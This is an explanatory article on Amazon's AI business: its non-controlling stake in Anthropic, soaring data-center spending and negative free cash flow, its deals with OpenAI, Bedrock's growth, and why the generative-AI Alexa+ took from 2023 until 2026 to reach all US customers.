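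Amazon's investment does not give it control of Anthropic. Its shares carry no vote, and Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally chooses most of the directors. The trust is meant to help balance profit against Anthropic's stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

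Voting rules don't remove commercial pressure, though. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. Mowshowitz concluded from the same filing that Anthropic would not unilaterally slow frontier AI development, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. Having to pay one supplier $110 billion gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep releasing better models, even if that supplier never asks it to.

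### The cost of the data centers

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers, chips and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from operations minus capital expenditure. The table's figures come from Amazon's results for 2023, 2024, 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, with incentives and proceeds from equipment sales deducted from capital expenditure.

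| Period | Amazon's capital expenditure | Amazon's free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $48 billion | $37 billion |
| 2024 | $78 billion | $38 billion |
| 2025 | $128 billion | $11 billion |
| 12 months to September 2026 | $211 billion | −$42 billion |

In the last of these periods, Amazon's operations brought in a record $168 billion in cash, but its capital expenditure was $211 billion. In 2021 Stone had defended the company against critics of its accounts by saying that most AWS profits were going into more data centers. By 2026 its capital expenditure exceeded the cash from AWS, the stores and advertising combined.

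Jassy planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 and raised the figure to $220 billion in July, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The total also covers robots and satellites. He expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the October earnings call.

Amazon's rivals have also increased their capital spending. Alphabet reported capital expenditure of about $32 billion in 2023, $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Meta's figures were about $28 billion, $39 billion and $72 billion. Microsoft spent $28 billion on property and equipment in the year ending June 2023, $44 billion the next year and $65 billion the year after. Axios reported in June that the five largest cloud builders would spend over $750 billion in 2026. Even Alphabet, long one of the world's richest companies,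 planned to raise $80 billion from investors to help pay for its share. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much.

Amazon can report record operating margins while running short of cash because it pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over several years when calculating profit. In 2025 it shortened the expected life of some servers from six years to five because AI was making equipment outdated sooner. For those servers, every $6 million spent now reduces annual profit by $1.2 million instead of $1 million. Most of the 2026 spending has therefore not yet reduced Amazon's profits, and if the chips become outdated in less than five years, those profits will turn out to have been too high.

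So far the new capacity is selling. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. AWS had $578 billion of signed but unfulfilled orders. Investors were less sure, and Amazon's shares fell 7% after the results.

### OpenAI joins AWS

Amazon also made deals with OpenAI. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing power from AWS over seven years, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI also plans to use Trainium from 2027. The charge of circularity applies to these deals too, and OpenAI has a weaker defense against it, since Axios reported in June that the company was missing its internal revenue targets.

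By October 2026, Bedrock customers could choose between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and models from several other companies, including the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. This is very close to what Kantrowitz described in 2023. In *Amazon's "any model you want" strategy* (2024), Matt Garman, Selipsky's successor, told Axios that Amazon deliberately stepped back to think about infrastructure while "everybody launched chatbots". Wood and Jassy had said much the same before anyone knew whether the plan would work, so Amazon didn't invent this explanation afterward, though it is a convenient one for being late.

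One of the doubts Stone's desk raised in 2023, about Bedrock, lasted only months. Amazon opened the service to all customers that September (Fortune, 2023). In the third quarter of 2026, the largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much on it as a year earlier. The fear that AWS would lose the cloud business has not come true either. AWS sales grew 19% in the last quarter of 2024, 24% a year later and 39% in the third quarter of 2026, when they reached an annual rate of $184 billion.

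The desk was right that Amazon lacked a leading model, and Amazon still lacks one, since Nova is not among the strongest public models. Amazon has made a great deal of money selling other companies' models, as it planned, but Anthropic and OpenAI can also sell through its rivals. In the 2023 coverage, the question was whether customers would come to AWS for AI at all. They have, and the harder question now is whether they will keep paying long enough to cover data centers that already cost more than Amazon earns in cash.

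## Why did Alexa take so long to gain generative AI?

In September 2023, the month Bedrock opened to all customers, Amazon demonstrated an Alexa that could hold a conversation, but it did not release the new Alexa to everyone in the United States until February 2026. Bedrock was a new service with no existing users, while Alexa was already in hundreds of millions of devices, and people expected their timers and lights to keep working as Amazon replaced the software behind them. Former employees say poor management slowed the work further.

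### How Amazon built the first Alexa

Stone opens *Amazon Unbound* with Alexa, and he retold the story in Bloomberg's podcast *Amazon Part 2*. In his account, the idea came from Jeff Bezos, a science-fiction fan who expected people to talk to computers one day. Bezos once insisted on keeping a microphone in a Kindle that had no use for one. In January 2011, he emailed colleagues to propose "a $20 device with its brains in the cloud", controlled entirely by voice. He was also pressing his executives to help AWS, and in Acquired's *Amazon Unbound (with Brad Stone)* (2021), Stone described Alexa as a consumer application of that business.

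Bezos gave the project to Greg Hart, an aide with no hardware experience, and sketched the device for him on a whiteboard. The sketch showed a speaker, a microphone and a mute button. Stone said in WBUR's *The Prime Effect* (2021) that Amazon later gave him the drawing.

Bezos wanted to release the device within a year, but it took almost four. He met the team as often as every other day and chose the name Alexa himself. When he realized that his engineers would need years to catch up with Google, he told them they weren't taking the work seriously and walked out.

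The engineers' hardest problem was getting the device to recognize speech from across a room. People hold a phone close to their mouths, but a distant speaker also picks up echoes, music and other people's conversations. Jeff Adams, a speech expert who joined when Amazon bought the startup Yap, warned that the goals were unrealistic. Hart's team told him to hire more people and take as long as he needed. Yap's software turned speech into text. Amazon also bought Ivona, a Polish company whose software turned text into speech by joining fragments of an actor's recordings.

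Alexa needed far more recordings than employees could supply by testing prototypes at home. In a program called AMPED, Amazon rented houses and apartments, at first around Boston, and paid people to read scripts aloud in them. The readers did not know why they were there, or that prototypes hidden under cloth were recording them. Stone reports that by 2014 Amazon had 10,000 times as much speech data as before. The recordings helped Alexa recognize words in a noisy room, but scripted speech could teach it little about conversation.

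Bezos wanted a personal assistant that could do anything. His engineers and marketers feared releasing something impractical and wanted a music player. Stone told WBUR that they "kind of compromised in the middle". The resulting product sold very well, but most people used it as a kitchen timer and trivia machine, according to *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant* (Day and Gurman, 2025).

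### One request in the old design and the new

Suppose someone cooking wants to set an eight-minute timer and dim the lights. With the older Alexa, the cook says, "Alexa, set a timer for eight minutes." Software on the device listens for the wake word, "Alexa", and sends the audio that follows to AWS. According to Amazon, a speech recognizer there turns the audio into text and detects when the cook has stopped talking.

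The software then matches the text to an intent, one of a list of tasks Alexa can perform. Here the intent is "set a timer", and the software also picks out the duration, eight minutes. It passes that number to a fixed function, which starts the timer, and plays a standard confirmation. The lights usually need a second command. "Dim the kitchen lights to 30 percent" matches a different intent, with a device and a brightness level as its details.

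This design is fast, cheap and predictable, but Amazon's engineers have to anticipate what people will ask for. In *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, Goldman (2024) described the old Alexa as a collection of small machine-learning models and thousands of handwritten rules. If the cook says, "I'm making a ramen egg, and it's too bright in here," Alexa may have no rule that fits.

Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices division, explained the design of Alexa+ in The Verge's *Amazon's Panos Panay on the long road to Alexa's AI overhaul* (2025). A large language model works out what the person wants and routes the request to a suitable model, which then picks one or more "experts", Panay's name for services such as music or photos. Panay said that "I'm making a ramen egg" is now enough for Alexa+ to start an eight-minute timer.

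For the cook's full request, the system has to infer the eight minutes, identify "here" as the kitchen and choose a brightness. It must then turn these guesses into exact commands, because a light needs a device name and a number. A language model can get either wrong. It can also tell the cook that the lights are dimmer when they haven't changed, which is worse than the old Alexa's apology for not understanding.

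Small error rates matter at Alexa's scale. Amazon told Goldman that customers used Alexa tens of millions of times an hour. A 1% failure rate would mean hundreds of thousands of failed requests an hour.

Speed is another difficulty, because a language model produces its answer piece by piece and Alexa+ may use several models before it acts. People typing at a keyboard will wait a few seconds for a good answer, but they expect a light to turn on as soon as they ask.

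Panay acknowledged that each reply also costs more, but he expected Amazon's Trainium chips to lower the cost. The Alexa division was reportedly already losing billions of dollars a year.

When Panay arrived, people asked why Amazon didn't simply replace Alexa's brain with a language model. He answered that Alexa would talk at length and "everything else breaks".

### The 2023 demonstration and the missed dates

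On September 20, 2023, Dave Limp, Panay's predecessor, showed reporters a feature called Let's Chat. Bloomberg's *Amazon Debuts Generative AI Alexa, New Smart Glasses and TV Sticks*, which came from Stone's desk, called the event a pitch to keep Alexa relevant. Amazon boasted of a new speech-recognition engine that could handle the natural pauses in people's speech. Press Herald (2023) reported that Alexa paused awkwardly that day and that Limp had to repeat some requests before it answered. A *Washington Post* reviewer, whose article also ran in the Anchorage Daily News (2023), watched Alexa repeatedly get questions wrong.

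Bloomberg also reported that month, while Stone still ran the desk, that Panay would leave Microsoft to take over Amazon's devices unit. Panay had led Microsoft's Surface computers and later Windows.

Amazon invited customers to register for the new Alexa and aimed to have a test version ready in early 2024. Engadget's *Amazon reportedly bumped back its AI-powered Alexa to next year*, summarizing a later Bloomberg report, says Jassy quizzed a prototype about sports in 2023 and it made up the score of a recent game. He and other executives still thought it was good enough to proceed.

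The fullest accounts of what went wrong came in 2024 from *Fortune*, and from Bloomberg reporters Stone no longer managed.

Goldman interviewed more than a dozen former employees for *Fortune* in June 2024. They said the version in the demonstration had failed Amazon's own test for release. One problem was a shortage of training data. Customers had spent years learning to speak to Alexa in short commands, so Amazon had few real conversations to use and had to generate artificial ones. A former research scientist said the Alexa model had trained on 3 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.

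The division's structure made this worse. Separate teams for music, shopping and the home each wanted to adjust the shared model with their own data. When the music team trained it on music requests, it could get worse at controlling lights, because new training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One scientist compared the search for settings that suited 12 teams to a lottery.

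Amazon's spokesperson said the former scientists' information was dated. She denied that Alexa was a low priority and said the company had hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The sources' anonymity and possible resentment are good reasons for caution, as they were with Stone's own reporting on Amazon. But many of the scientists had left Amazon within the previous six months, and documents that *Fortune* obtained later that year supported much of the technical criticism.

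*Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024) described more than a dozen pages that employees wrote between August and November. Employees wrote that slow replies remained "a critical issue". Testers gave the new Alexa an average satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, against a target of 5.5. At least three target dates for announcing it had passed in 2024, most recently November 14. Employees expected it to launch with just over 300 outside apps, compared with about 100,000 on the old Alexa. In addition, 3.8 million people had Echo devices too old to run it. Amazon replied that some of the plans no longer matched what it would release.

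Bloomberg reported in October that the launch would slip to 2025. One of Bloomberg's sources said Alexa had more in common with "an automated phone tree than AI", according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon wants to make Alexa an AI powerhouse*. Attempts to improve Alexa's conversation had also made it worse at controlling people's homes.

Employees complained to Bloomberg and *Fortune* that the project had no clear vision. Stone had raised a related worry in May 2021, before Bezos stepped down as chief executive. He told WBUR that Bezos was fundamental to Amazon's inventiveness, and wondered who would replace him. The Alexa delay does not prove Stone right, because Bezos's Alexa was also years late by his own schedule, and *Fortune*'s sources complained of impossible deadlines as well as a lack of direction. A more forceful boss might have settled the fights between teams, but that would not have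 stopped the language model from making things up.

### Amazon's explanation

Jassy and Panay both attributed the delay to building something more ambitious than a chatbot. Fortune (2024) reported that Jassy said on an October 2024 earnings call that the next assistants would be better at taking action as well as answering questions. He gave no release date. Panay told The Verge that Jassy had wanted urgency but was extraordinarily patient about getting the product right. "We didn't move slow," Panay said, and he thought Amazon had arrived "at the right time".

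The technical part of this explanation is convincing. Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on advanced AI, gave the *Financial Times* a similar list of problems, including made-up answers and slow replies, according to Tech.co's *Amazon Explains Why AI Alexa Isn’t Ready, Despite Years of Development*. Apple, which had even more money and a similar assistant in Siri, struggled with the same kind of upgrade, which suggests that Amazon's bureaucracy was not the only cause.

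Panay's claim about timing is harder to accept. Amazon chose to show the product in September 2023 and then repeatedly missed its own deadlines, so it was late by its own standards as well as its critics'. The engineering was difficult, which explains why the work took years, but not why executives thought it was nearly finished. Still, waiting was probably better than releasing the 2023 version. Day and Gurman reported that some devices stopped working completely in internal tests, and that Amazon feared it would get only one good chance to win people back.

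### The launch and what followed

Amazon announced Alexa+ in New York on February 26, 2025. Panay had what he said was a live conversation with it, and a video showed it booking concert tickets and texting a babysitter. Alexa+ runs on Amazon's own models and Anthropic's Claude, Big Technology noted. In 2024, *Fortune*'s sources had said that privacy concerns kept the Alexa team from using Claude. Amazon denied this.

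Alexa+ cost $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for members of Prime, which cost about $15 a month, so almost anyone who wanted Alexa+ would do better to join Prime. Panay credited Jassy with the pricing and said the aim was to get people onto Prime, where the service works best with Amazon's music, video and photos. Dave Lee, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, wrote in *Hey, Alexa, Do You Finally Have a Real Business Model?* (Lee, 2025) that Amazon had made a strong pitch for Alexa's new purpose.

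A limited number of customers got access to Alexa+ from March. In July, Fortune ran a headline questioning whether a "pretty good" Alexa+ was good enough for a comeback, which was kinder than most of Alexa's press in 2024. Gerut (2025) reported in *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* that by December Panay was promoting it as a way to keep track of a household, including who had fed the dog. These uses are modest compared with Bezos's original vision, but they require a memory and an understanding of ordinary speech that the old Alexa lacked.

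Amazon opened Alexa+ to the whole country two months later. It has also combined Alexa+ with Rufus, its AI shopping assistant, according to GeekWire's *Alexa+*. Amazon spent years trying to get people to shop through Alexa, with little success. Prime members pay nothing extra for Alexa+, so the number of people who have it is a poor measure of how much they value it. Whether they buy more from Amazon or keep Prime for longer would be a better test of whether Alexa+ can cover its higher running costs.
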